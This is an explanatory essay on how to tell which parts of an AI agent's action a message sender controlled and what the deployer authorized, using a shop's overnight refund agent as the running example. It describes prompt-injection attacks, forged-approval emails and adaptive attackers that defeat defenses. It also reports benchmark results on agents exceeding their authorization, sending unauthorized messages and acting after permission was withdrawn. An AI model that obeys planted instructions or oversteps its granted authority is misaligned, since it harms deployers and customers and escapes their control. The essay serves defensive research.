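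The degrees describe which part of the action the sender supplies. They don't rank the sender's freedom or the possible damage. Freedom can at least be measured in bits, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that a sender who can pick one of *n* values has at most log₂ *n* bits of influence. Choosing among the shop's four actions gives the sender at most 2 bits. Choosing an amount up to $200, to the cent, gives about 14, and choosing a sixteen-digit card number, whose last digit is a checksum, gives about 50. But most customers would care more about whether they get a refund or a voucher than about whether they get $59.99 or $59.98.

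### How labels follow a customer's words

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and updates them as a program uses the data. An integrity label records whether untrusted sources influenced a value. A control label marks a point in the program and records whether untrusted data influenced the decision to reach it. (The literature calls this the program-counter label.)

The method dates from the 1970s. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied it to AI agents, and papers on newer designs compare them with both. CaMeL uses two language models. One turns the user's request into code and never receives outside text. The other reads the outside text and can return values, but can't call tools. CaMeL records where each value came from, and each tool has a policy on which sources it accepts. FIDES instead keeps a single label for everything its planning model has read. Once that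 model reads an untrusted email, FIDES lowers the label and checks every later tool call against it.

SPA, from August 2026, gives the clearest set of rules. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker then works through the plan:

1. The control label starts out equal to the label of the query, meaning the request that the plan is supposed to carry out. Any value the planner writes directly into the plan gets the query's label too.
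2. A value from outside gets the label of its source.
3. A value computed from several others gets the lowest of their labels. Having a language model summarize an untrusted email produces an untrusted summary.
4. If the plan tests a value to decide what to do next, the control label drops to that value's label throughout both branches. A loop over a list has the same effect.
5. Each tool has a minimum label for its inputs. If any step falls short, the checker rejects the whole plan.

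If "trusted" counts as 1 and "untrusted" as 0, the calculation for each step is:

label of a step = min(control label, labels of all its inputs)

A single untrusted input makes the result 0. SPA tracks secrecy with a separate set of labels. It also stores labels with saved results, so a message retrieved later from memory is still marked as untrusted.

The control label records influence that the labels on details miss. Suppose the shop's rule is to credit $10 to a customer's account whenever a ticket contains the word "broken". The shop set the amount, so the amount is trusted. But the customer's wording decided whether the agent issued the credit, and only the control label records that.

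A message can also influence an action through a change the program doesn't make. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL lowers a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Their example concerns a leaked bank balance, but the same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose the agent marks every ticket "no review needed" and changes the mark only if the ticket mentions a second card. If a customer avoids mentioning one, the mark stays, and its label doesn't record the influence of the customer's wording. SPA avoids this problem by checking both branches in advance and preventing values set inside a branch from being used outside it.

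### Labelling the refund twice

SPA needs a starting query, which Girrens and Wang assume is trusted because it represents the task the agent is authorized to perform. That assumption makes sense when an agent's owner types a request. Nobody typed one at 02:14, so the shop has to decide whether the ticket or the standing instruction counts as the query.

Suppose the plan extracts the order number and amount from the ticket, looks up the order, checks the shop's three conditions and calls the refund tool, which requires trusted input.

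| Point in the plan | Ticket as the query | Standing instruction as the query |
|---|---|---|
| Control label at the start | Trusted | Trusted |
| Order number and amount | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Order record, including the card | Trusted | Untrusted, because an untrusted number selected it |
| Control label after the conditions | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Refund | Goes ahead | The checker rejects the plan |

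Treating the ticket as the query makes every instruction in it trusted. The checker would therefore allow the honest refund, but it would also allow a ticket that told the agent to email the week's orders to a stranger. A designer could easily make this mistake when connecting SPA to a Copilot Studio trigger, because the trigger combines the ticket with the maker's directions and the designer might pass on the whole message as the query.

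The shop could label the ticket untrusted and still use it as the query. The control label would then start at 0 and stay there, so the agent couldn't use any tool that required trusted input, whatever the ticket said. Either way, the labels no longer show which decisions were the customer's and which were the shop's.

The labels are accurate when the standing instruction is the query. They show that the customer supplied the order and the amount, that the ticket influenced the decision to pay, and even that the customer had some influence over the card by choosing which order the agent looked up. But the checker rejects a refund that the shop wants to pay.

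The labels also separate timing from content, though only under some triggers. Suppose the agent sends the duty manager a fixed note for each ticket. With an instant trigger, the ticket causes the run, but its text affects neither the note nor the decision to send it, so every label on the note is trusted. If the agent loops through the night's tickets at 09:00, the same note gets an untrusted control label, because the list of tickets determines how many notes go out.

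Rejecting useful work is a general problem for SPA. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks where some of the material agents read contains planted instructions. The label checks cut the share of harmless tasks their agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because plans fed outside data into tools that required something more trustworthy, as the refund does. The checks reduced successful attacks only from four in 949 to none, so most of the protection on this benchmark came from writing the plan before reading any outside text.

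### Marking a customer's figure as trusted

The shop needs a way to mark a customer's order number as good enough for a refund. Programmers call this endorsement, which means the program deliberately relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues built endorsement into LLMbda, a small formal language (a "calculus") for writing agents, and used a proof-checking program to verify LLMbda's main security theorems.

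An endorsement in LLMbda can't raise a value above the control label at the point where it happens. In the 1-and-0 notation:

label after endorsement = min(control label, label requested)

The order of the steps therefore matters. If the shop's program endorses the order number and the amount as soon as it extracts them, the lookup, the conditions and the refund are all trusted. If it tests the conditions first, the control label drops to 0 and the later endorsement has no effect. Without this rule, a customer's wording could determine whether the program trusted the customer. The rule also makes any endorsement ineffective in code that an agent builds from an attacker's text, unless the text was already endorsed.

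Garby and colleagues suggest a second mark for values that have already been endorsed, to stop one endorsement from leading to another. The mark would also help with attribution. After an ordinary endorsement, the $60 looks exactly like a figure the shop chose, and the label no longer shows the customer's part in it. The extra mark would show that the figure is trusted only because somebody decided to trust it. A log that keeps the original source would be better still, since the mark doesn't identify whose figure it was.

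Endorsement is easiest to defend when the possible values form a short fixed list, such as refund, replacement, voucher and staff. A program can then endorse the customer's choice and let the trusted copy through only if that choice is on the list. There is no such list for amounts or account numbers. Garby and colleagues say the user's delegation justifies trusting those, since someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has authorized it to rely on that file. They say the endorsement records this trust rather than creating it.

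They tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with three language models. Of 1,296 runs under attack, the attacker succeeded in two. Both were the same case, in which the user told the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without endorsement the label checks block this attack, but the agent also becomes less useful. For the two models tested both ways, completed runs on harmless tasks fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26, out of 48. (The samples are small and the error margins overlap.)

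Those two failures resemble the refund more closely than the other 1,294 runs do. The user had asked the agent to base a payment on somebody's text, and the agent did so. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and considered it outside what their system was meant to stop. Labels can show that the payee came from the file, but not whether the file's writer was honest.

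In the banking tests, how hard an attack was to stop also depended on which part of the action an outsider could influence. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool or a file that the agent's plan would never include. Planning before reading outside text generally stops such attacks. The other 47 were harder to stop because the user's task already called for the steps the attacker wanted, so the attacker might only have to change a detail.

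### Replaying a step with the commands taken out

Labels show which data could have influenced an action. Replay tests look for actual influence.

AttriGuard uses replays to stop prompt injections while an agent is working. It divides tool calls into two categories. A call is "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is "observation-driven" if the agent made it only because outside text influenced the agent "beyond what is warranted by" the task.

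They define the size of that influence as a difference between two log probabilities:

control effect = log *p*(call | text as it stands) − log *p*(call | text that informs but doesn't steer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would pay a refund 95% of the time with the ticket as written and 90% of the time with a version that kept the facts but didn't push the agent towards any action. The control effect is about 0.05, using natural logarithms. If the figures for emailing the order list were 60% and 1%, the control effect would be about 4.1.

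Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison:

1. The agent reads the outside text and proposes a tool call, which AttriGuard holds back.
2. Another model rewrites the text. It turns anything that looks like code or a function call into ordinary prose, and turns commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.
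3. The agent repeats the step with the rewritten text. AttriGuard keeps the record of its earlier actions the same, so that the two runs don't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
4. AttriGuard looks for the same call in the repeat. If the tool matches but the details differ, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. The original call runs if it passes. Otherwise the agent gets an empty result and a warning.

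In the shop example, the standing instruction would take the place of the user's task, and an honest ticket should pass. Its rewritten version would report that a customer wants $60 back on a certain order, and the standing instruction gives the agent a reason to pay. A ticket that told the agent to email the order list would become a report that someone wants the list emailed, which the standing instruction gives the agent no reason to do.

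He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four standard attack types. No attack succeeded in their main comparison, which covered two of the models. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks in one category succeeded when the researchers removed only the code-like structure and left the commands unchanged. The way a text addresses a language model evidently has a large effect on what the model does, even when the facts stay the same.

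An automated attacker that could study AttriGuard and try up to 200 times on each of 61 cases succeeded in 6.6% of them (four cases) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% (six cases) with Llama 3.3 70B. MELON, a rival defense that had stopped every ordinary attack on the same cases, failed in 82% of them against this kind of attacker. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time a task took.

Before testing, He and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user hands a decision over completely to outside text. Their example is "Complete the to-do list in this file". Anyone who can edit the file can get the agent to do anything by adding an item, without an injection. The shop's agent is close to this case, but its standing instruction lets the ticket determine the order and the amount, not whether to email strangers.

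### Finding the step where outside text took over

An agent may read a harmful message early in a run and act on it several steps later. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that looks for the step at which the agent acts on the message. Each time the agent receives outside material, the defense can repeat the agent's next step under four conditions. These combine either the user's real request or a fixed audit question about whether the material is meant to direct the agent with either the original material or a cleaned copy. The cleaned copy removes only the passages identified as commands in the audit.

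The most important comparison keeps the user's request the same:

score = share of runs with the original material that propose the action − share of runs with the cleaned material that propose it

AgentSentry normally runs each condition once, so a score of 1 means that the action disappeared when the commands were removed. It raises an alarm if the score is 1 and the audit also found a command that cleaning removes. It can also raise an alarm if the pattern over three consecutive steps suggests outside control, or if the agent proposes something that an earlier audit had exposed.

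In one test, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read, forward and delete email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact, then creating the lunch event. It still made both proposals after the cleaning, so they came from the user's request, although the agent had already read the planted text. At the third step it proposed reading the user's unread email. It no longer proposed this after the cleaning, so AgentSentry blocked the step, and the agent finished arranging the lunch. A log of only what the agent had read would have listed the same calendar entry for all three steps.

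Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks against AgentSentry in 949 AgentDojo cases for each of three models. It intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard, they got worse results than its developers, He and colleagues, had reported. On average, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard intervened wrongly in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two teams used different models and partly different attacks, and He and colleagues excluded some tasks, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But each team had an interest in its own system doing well, and an independent comparison would be more convincing than either team's results. Both teams also used models well behind the best available by autumn 2026.

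Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the run and the kind of influence:

- **Attacks adapted to AgentSentry.** Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry raised an alarm in 18, placed the takeover within one step of the right point in 17, and prevented 17.
- **Longer runs.** Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacked workflows in which the harmful text took effect after a delay, passed through memory or was spread over several sources. Eleven attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also interfered with 9 of 96 harmless workflows.
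- **Agents on OpenClaw**, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*. AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 harmless ones.

In half of the longer runs, the agent sent its message to the right person with the right tool but had collected too much material for it. The final step looked normal on its own, and the influence was visible only as a trend over several steps. When Zhang and colleagues turned off AgentSentry's trend detection, successful attacks of this type rose from 7 to 43 out of 48. The shop could have the same problem if its agent sent a customer a polite acknowledgement that included somebody else's address.

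In the two adapted attacks that AgentSentry failed to prevent, the outside text gave a false recipient as though it were an ordinary fact. Cleaning the text made no difference because it contained no command to remove. Zhang and colleagues say that replaying a step doesn't establish whether a plausible detail is true. This kind of replay can therefore detect a new instruction much more reliably than a false detail.

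### Why deleting the ticket isn't enough

A simpler replay test would be to delete the ticket and see whether the agent still pays. It wouldn't, but that doesn't indicate a problem, because without a ticket the agent also wouldn't issue a partial refund, send a replacement lamp or leak the order list. Deletion shows that the sender had some influence, but it gives the same result for all four degrees of content control.

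CausalArmor, another defense that Zhang and colleagues tested, removes pieces of outside text to estimate the influence of each, then cleans those with too much influence. It intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to remove outside control without also removing facts the task needs. A customer's ticket is an extreme example because it contains nearly all of those facts and is also the reason for acting.

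The shop can learn more by changing the ticket than by deleting it. It could change only "$25" to "$20". If the payment changed to match, the customer's figure set the amount. It could then change only the order number, and after that only the tone. If an angrier ticket got a larger refund, the customer would have control that the shop probably never meant to give. Each version needs several runs. Comparing the results shows which details of the action depend on which words in the ticket, and doesn't require knowing what the shop permitted.

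But the map can't always separate a choice among permitted actions from a new instruction. Suppose a customer's message includes a sentence asking for a new lamp. The agent sends one, but would have given a refund without that sentence. If the standing instruction allows replacements, the customer made a choice that the shop had offered. If it allows only refunds, the sentence was a new instruction, and the agent obeyed a stranger. The action depends on the customer's words in the same way in both cases, and only the permission differs.

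AttriGuard's definition handles this by counting only influence beyond what the user's task warrants. He and colleagues wrote it for agents whose users give them a task, but a message-triggered agent has no such user when it runs. The natural substitute is the standing instruction, so the test becomes whether the ticket influenced the action beyond what that instruction warranted. He and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves. If it is right, content attribution depends on authorization, because an investigator has to know which details the deployer left for senders to supply in order to tell whether a sender supplied one or gave an order.

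Content and authorization are separate questions, because what the shop permitted doesn't change what each part of the action depended on. A customer who writes "$25" and receives $25 determined the amount, even if the shop had forbidden partial refunds. Authorization matters only for judging whether that influence went too far. In practice, this is usually what people want to know, which may be why the two questions are easy to confuse.

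A replay test works less well when the standing instruction is vague. If the shop tells its agent to "do whatever the customer needs", it is hard to name any influence that goes beyond the instruction, so the test has nothing to measure against. As with the to-do list, the more a deployer leaves to its senders, the less a replay test can find, even though the senders control more.

Information-flow tracking has the same dependence. Its labels correctly mark the customer's figure as untrusted, and the refund can go ahead only if somebody endorses the figure. Garby and colleagues justify that endorsement by delegation. Labels and replays work quite differently, so this is some support for the inference that using either one requires knowing what the deployer allowed outsiders to decide.

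Suppose a customer asks for $60 back on a lamp that cost $45. The request meets all three conditions, and a replay would show that the customer's figure set the amount. But the shop's instruction is unclear about whether the customer was entitled to set it, because "up to $200" could mean any sum the customer named or only the price of the goods.

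## What was authorized in advance, and by whom

The shop might have noticed the problem with the $45 lamp if it had written its permission as a rule that software can check. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that sits between a model and its tools and applies such rules. Each rule tests which tool the model wants to use, what it has put in the tool's fields and the current state of the system. The software then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. In that form, the shop's rule allows a call if all of these hold:

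- tool = refund
- amount ≤ $200
- card = the card that paid for the order
- today − delivery date ≤ 30 days

A $60 refund on a $45 lamp meets all four conditions. To prevent it, the shop would have to add that a refund can't exceed the price paid minus any earlier refunds on the order. If earlier refunds weren't subtracted, a customer could claim the $45 twice. The $200 ceiling applies to each refund separately, so a customer who paid $500 for a sofa could recover all of it with three tickets. If the shop meant $200 per order, it needs another condition that limits the order's total refunds.

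| Condition | Where the value should come from | What the customer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the refund tool | The model's proposed call | Whether to ask for a refund |
| The amount is at most $200 | The ticket | Any amount up to the ceiling |
| The card is the original one | The order record | Nothing, once she has named the order |
| Delivery was in the last 30 days | The delivery record | Which recent order to name, and when to write |

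The source of each value matters as much as the limit on it. If the agent takes the delivery date from the ticket, a customer can get around the 30-day limit by writing a false date.

### What "handle returns" hands over

Suppose the shop had written only "handle returns" and connected a payment tool that accepts any amount and any card. A customer could propose the amount, the card and the reason, and the model would decide whether paying counted as handling a return. The model might refuse, but nothing the shop wrote would rule out a $400 refund to a new card, and it would be hard to establish afterwards whether the shop had authorized one.

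Explicitly stating a limit can greatly change what agents do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an internal task that its user had authorized, such as creating a ticket, and to message an outside contact, which she had not authorized. When the user had described only what the assistant could do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When she added that outside messages needed her sign-off, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of scenarios and the other two never did.

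The colleague's emails contained no false claims. The agents seem to have treated permission for one request as permission for the other because both arrived together. A customer who asks for a refund and a copy of the shop's supplier list might benefit from the same mistake without meaning to trick anyone.

### What a grant of authority contains

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as a power, granted by a system, to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. It calls each holder of such a power a Principal. A Principal can be a person or a language model, provided the system can attribute its contributions to it individually. A Principal's authority signature lists the operations and decisions open to it, the resources these apply to, and any approvals involved.

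In the refund example, the agent's operation is paying refunds of up to $200. The resources are the shop's money and the orders delivered in the last 30 days, and no approval is needed. The agent counts as a Principal here, although that doesn't make it legally responsible. The customer doesn't have this authority because the shop gave her no power over its money. "Handle returns" leaves the operation and the resources vague and doesn't mention approval.

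Chen and colleagues measure an agent's authority by the outcomes it can bring about, because a limit on one tool may not stop the agent from reaching the same outcome with another. The coding agent OpenCode has a planning mode that blocks the ordinary way of editing files, but the agent can still run commands that change them. Chen and colleagues examined 599 outcomes, and OpenCode could bring about the same 537 in its planning mode as in its building mode. The shop would make a similar mistake if it capped refunds at $200 but let the agent issue unlimited store credit.

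*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list for agents that pass work to other agents. Each grant specifies the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations, how many more times the holder can delegate, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. The grants have no field for an amount of money or the text of a message.

### A permitted channel that outsiders can see

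Proposition 1 of Tran-Truong and colleagues shows why the missing fields matter. It concerns a monitor that checks everything in such a grant but ignores the content and size of messages. If the monitor permits messages to a destination that outsiders can see, some run will send secret information there with the monitor's approval.

To prove this, suppose the shop's agent may email customers about their orders. It writes two emails to the same customer. One confirms her refund, and the other does the same but also includes a stranger's home address. Both have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination. The monitor must allow the first email, or the agent couldn't do its job. Since the monitor can't distinguish the two, it must also allow the second.

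The argument depends on the labels being identical. If a reliable system had labeled the stranger's address as another customer's data, the monitor could have blocked it. But in some of the tests, an agent could declare its own labels and leave one out. Labels also can't help when the shop permits a kind of data but would object to a particular piece of it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 26 attacks designed to probe the limits of an agent's permissions. Their monitor let three leaks through, all in comments on a public code repository, where the agent was supposed to post. A different monitor, which read the content, stopped every leak but also blocked four of five harmless messages. The proposition doesn't cover the shop's $200 ceiling, because checking that ceiling means reading the amount, which is much easier than judging whether a paragraph discloses too much.

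A monitor also can't correct a permission that is too broad. In another test, narrow grants blocked all 45 attacks. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination "for convenience", 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the monitor worked exactly as before. The actions were scripted, so the figures show what an overly broad grant allows, not how often agents would take advantage of it.

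### Whether a sender can supply the authorization

Instead of just asking for something, the customer might write that a manager has already approved a $400 refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested such claims with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by only one clause. One version included a false claim that a person or policy had already authorized the recipient's assistant to act. The other had a neutral clause, which might mention that an automated reply would be fine.

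The assistant read each email under two kinds of instruction from its user. A restrictive instruction asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. A permissive one asked it to reply. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist prompt injection:

| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, false claim | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, false claim |
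|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% sent | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the rate of unauthorized replies by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. The larger failure is that both models often replied when the user had asked just for a summary, whether or not the email claimed authority.

The set-up probably contributed to that failure. The assistant's general instructions told it to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first, and listed ordinary communication norms as one thing that could make a reply appropriate. Some of the unauthorized replies were polite acknowledgements that a user might not have minded.

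Two programs for detecting prompt injection could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising because the programs received only the email, and an email can't establish whether its own claim of approval is true.

Newer models resisted the original emails much better, but not emails written specifically to mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorized reply to 0.67% of the originals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used an automated attacker that had access to the assistant's general instructions and could revise its email up to 45 times per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, generally by leading the assistant to attribute the sender's claim to the user. The most successful of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

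They argue that no policy can avoid this problem entirely when an agent can't check a claim. Suppose the manager really did approve the $400 in one case, and the customer invented the approval in another. The agent sees the same ticket in both. If it pays with probability *p*, then:

chance of paying on the false claim + chance of refusing the true one = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An agent that always pays will pay every liar. If it never pays, it will refuse every honest customer, and if it pays half the time, it will make some of both errors.

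This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it holds only if the two cases look identical to the agent, and that they haven't proved such cases exist in every deployment. If the agent can look up the manager's approval in the shop's records, the cases no longer look identical. The shop is well placed to keep such records because it gives the approvals. But it would still turn away an honest customer if the manager had agreed by phone and forgotten to record it.

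A sender can therefore report an authorization but can't create one by claiming it exists. But a customer can authorize what is hers to decide, such as a $20 charge to her own card for a more expensive lamp. The shop can also let an outsider approve something, for example by agreeing that a supplier may approve replacements by email. The supplier's email then authorizes the replacement, but the shop still has to check who sent it. The Instagram takeovers happened because Meta's system didn't make a comparable check.

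### How often agents exceed their instructions

An agent may also exceed a genuine permission without any false claim. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AgentSentry's) introduces a benchmark to measure this, with 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped.

Each task has an "authorization contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the agent's authorization. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that finds the cause and also posts the user's code on the forum has completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

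The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible and put the agents under 14 kinds of pressure. Five came from the user's own instructions or settings, including vague scope and an expired instruction that still seemed to apply. The other nine came from elsewhere, such as an inconvenient permitted method or a reasonable-sounding extra request from someone without authority. Only two of the 14, a direct injection and a forged approval or policy, were malicious.

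Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, produced 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of them, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate. Among runs that completed the task, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.1%, so completing the task is poor evidence that an agent stayed within its permission.

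In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). If the same is true of the shop's agent, a muddled but honest ticket could be more likely than a malicious one to produce an unauthorized refund, and a filter for malicious tickets would miss much of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so the rate in ordinary work would probably be lower. But they counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so they could have missed other ways an agent overstepped.

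Even reviewers who know what permission was given may disagree about what it covers. In one run, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the model judging the runs rated it acceptable. Their judgments matched on 97 of the 100 runs they were compared on.

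Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents that asked may have been more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that asking helped. The simulated user also always answered and knew what she wanted. The shop's agent has nobody to ask at 02:14, so the nearest equivalent would be to leave a doubtful ticket until morning.

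### Whether the permission still holds when the agent acts

Unlike the night clerk, an agent may keep following its rule after the owner has suspended refunds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which means checking authorization at the moment an action takes effect.

The check requires at least one complete justification for the exact action, so approval to change ticket 42 doesn't allow a change to ticket 99. The permission must still be in force, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any earlier steps must be complete, and the agent must be using a permitted route.

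The approval and the record it relies on have to come from the same justification. Suppose one manager approves a refund when the order record lists one broken lamp. The record then changes to two, and a second manager approves a refund based on the new record but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still in force and the record is up to date, but no approval in force covers the current record. A program that checked the approval and the record separately could miss this.

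A standing rule can satisfy the check, but at the time of payment the shop's software would have to derive a specific permission from it for this refund, covering the order, amount and card. The software would also have to look for the suspension where the owner had recorded it.

Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when their authorization changes partway through a job. Each of five models attempted 18 tasks under 16 conditions, for 288 runs per model. In some runs, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on after the agent had started preparing the action. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authorization when there was no final check to stop it.

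| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 (72%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 (94%) | 10 of 36 (28%) | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 (69%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 (83%) | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 (61%) |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests.)

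The first column is less informative about the models than the others because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so completing the task was bound to count as unauthorized. The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice. A status tool helped much less, mainly because most models didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12.

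A notice can't fully solve the problem, because the owner might withdraw permission just after the agent last looks, so the system that carries out the action has to make the final check. In the study, systems that did so let no unauthorized action through. That follows from their design, provided the shop's rule is complete and every payment goes through the check. In a separate speed test, the new software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds.

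Some deployed products have lacked such checks. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concerned OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is across the industry.

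### Approving each case

Instead of relying entirely on advance authorization, the shop could have a person approve each refund. Agentao's developers combine the two approaches in their example of a support-ticket agent with four tools. The agent can look up the customer, search the help pages and draft a reply without asking anyone. Sending the reply affects somebody outside the company, so whether the agent can send it or must leave a draft for a person to review depends on the company's policy.

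In Jin and colleagues' example, the policy allows the agent to send a reply if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model itself supplies this confidence value after reading the customer's message, so a persuasive ticket might raise it and make an automatic reply more likely. A limit on the type of reply, or on the customer's account, would be harder for a sender to influence. Jin and colleagues present the case as an illustration and report no measurements of how well the policy works.

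Vexa, a platform for running agents, documents a stricter design for email. The agent can read the mailbox but can't write to it or send anything. It can only propose a task, a draft or a message. A person approves the proposal, and separate, trusted code carries it out. A malicious email could still lead the agent to make a bad proposal, but the email would have no outside effect unless a person approved that proposal.

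Requiring approval limits what an agent can do alone more than what it can do with the user. Chen and colleagues examined 599 outcomes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the mode that asks for approval, Codex can achieve 318 of them alone and another 279 only with the user. Full access adds the remaining two and lets Codex achieve all 599 alone, so the user can no longer veto the 279.

An approver for the 02:14 refund would regain the final decision on whether to pay and would control the earliest time of payment. She would regain less control over the content. If she could only accept or reject the refund, the customer would still have chosen the order and the amount. She would control the amount too if she could change it, for example from $60 to $45.

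Approval can also go out of date. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents used LangChain, a framework for building agents, to request changes to tickets, and a simulated approver accepted them. The facts changed between the request and the approval, but LangChain didn't recheck them before acting. All 28 changes went through without valid authorization. A manager who approves a refund at nine based on a summary written at 02:14 could have the same problem if the customer has since said that the lamp works after all.

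Suppose the manager gets used to approving 300 refunds every morning and stops reading them. The shop still has the delay, and she can still stop everything if she hears about a problem. But she no longer judges individual refunds, so what the shop calls case approval is advance authorization with a wait. The log would misleadingly show that she had approved a particular $60 refund when she knew nothing about it. Chen and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect the change either, since it counts her as a necessary participant whether or not she reads anything.

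The shop could find out by occasionally adding a test refund that breaks its rule and seeing whether she rejects it. It could also let the agent pay ordinary refunds under the rule and send her only the unusual ones, so she would have more time to read each one.

### When the maker, the employer and the end user differ

So far "the shop" has meant a single deployer, but several people may be involved in giving permission. An employee may build the agent, her employer owns the money, and a colleague may switch the agent on for his own account, so the person who wrote the rule may not be the one who authorized the refund.

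DelegateGuard's rule for delegation helps here: a holder can pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it has. Tran-Truong and colleagues apply this to software agents, but it works just as well for employees. Suppose the employer lets the maker approve refunds of up to $100, and she gives the agent a $200 limit. If the agent runs on her credentials, as in the older Copilot Studio design, its authorized ceiling is the lower of the two:

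min($100, $200) = $100

The employer authorized the $60 refund through the maker. A $150 refund would satisfy the agent's rule, and the payment system might accept it, but the employer would not have authorized it. The maker can't authorize it herself, because the money isn't hers. The shop might still have to treat the payment as its own when dealing with the customer, since attribution is separate from authorization.

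Suppose the agent runs on the colleague's credentials, and the employer lets him approve up to $50. The ceiling becomes $50, so the $60 refund is unauthorized. If his limit were $300, the ceiling would be $200, because the agent's rule allows no more. The maker's $100 limit no longer matters, because the agent isn't using her authority. She wrote the rule, and the colleague chose to let the agent use his access, but the authority over the money still comes from the employer.

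DelegateGuard takes the first grant in a chain of delegation as given. It makes sense for that grant to come from whoever has the right to decide about the thing at stake. This is the employer for the shop's money and the owner for a personal mailbox, even if somebody else built the agent that reads the mailbox.

The maker's authority is less definite if her employer only told her to "set up something for returns". It then extends as far as the employer's words and conduct reasonably implied. That probably includes a $60 refund on a broken lamp, but it may be impossible to tell whether it includes one for $150.
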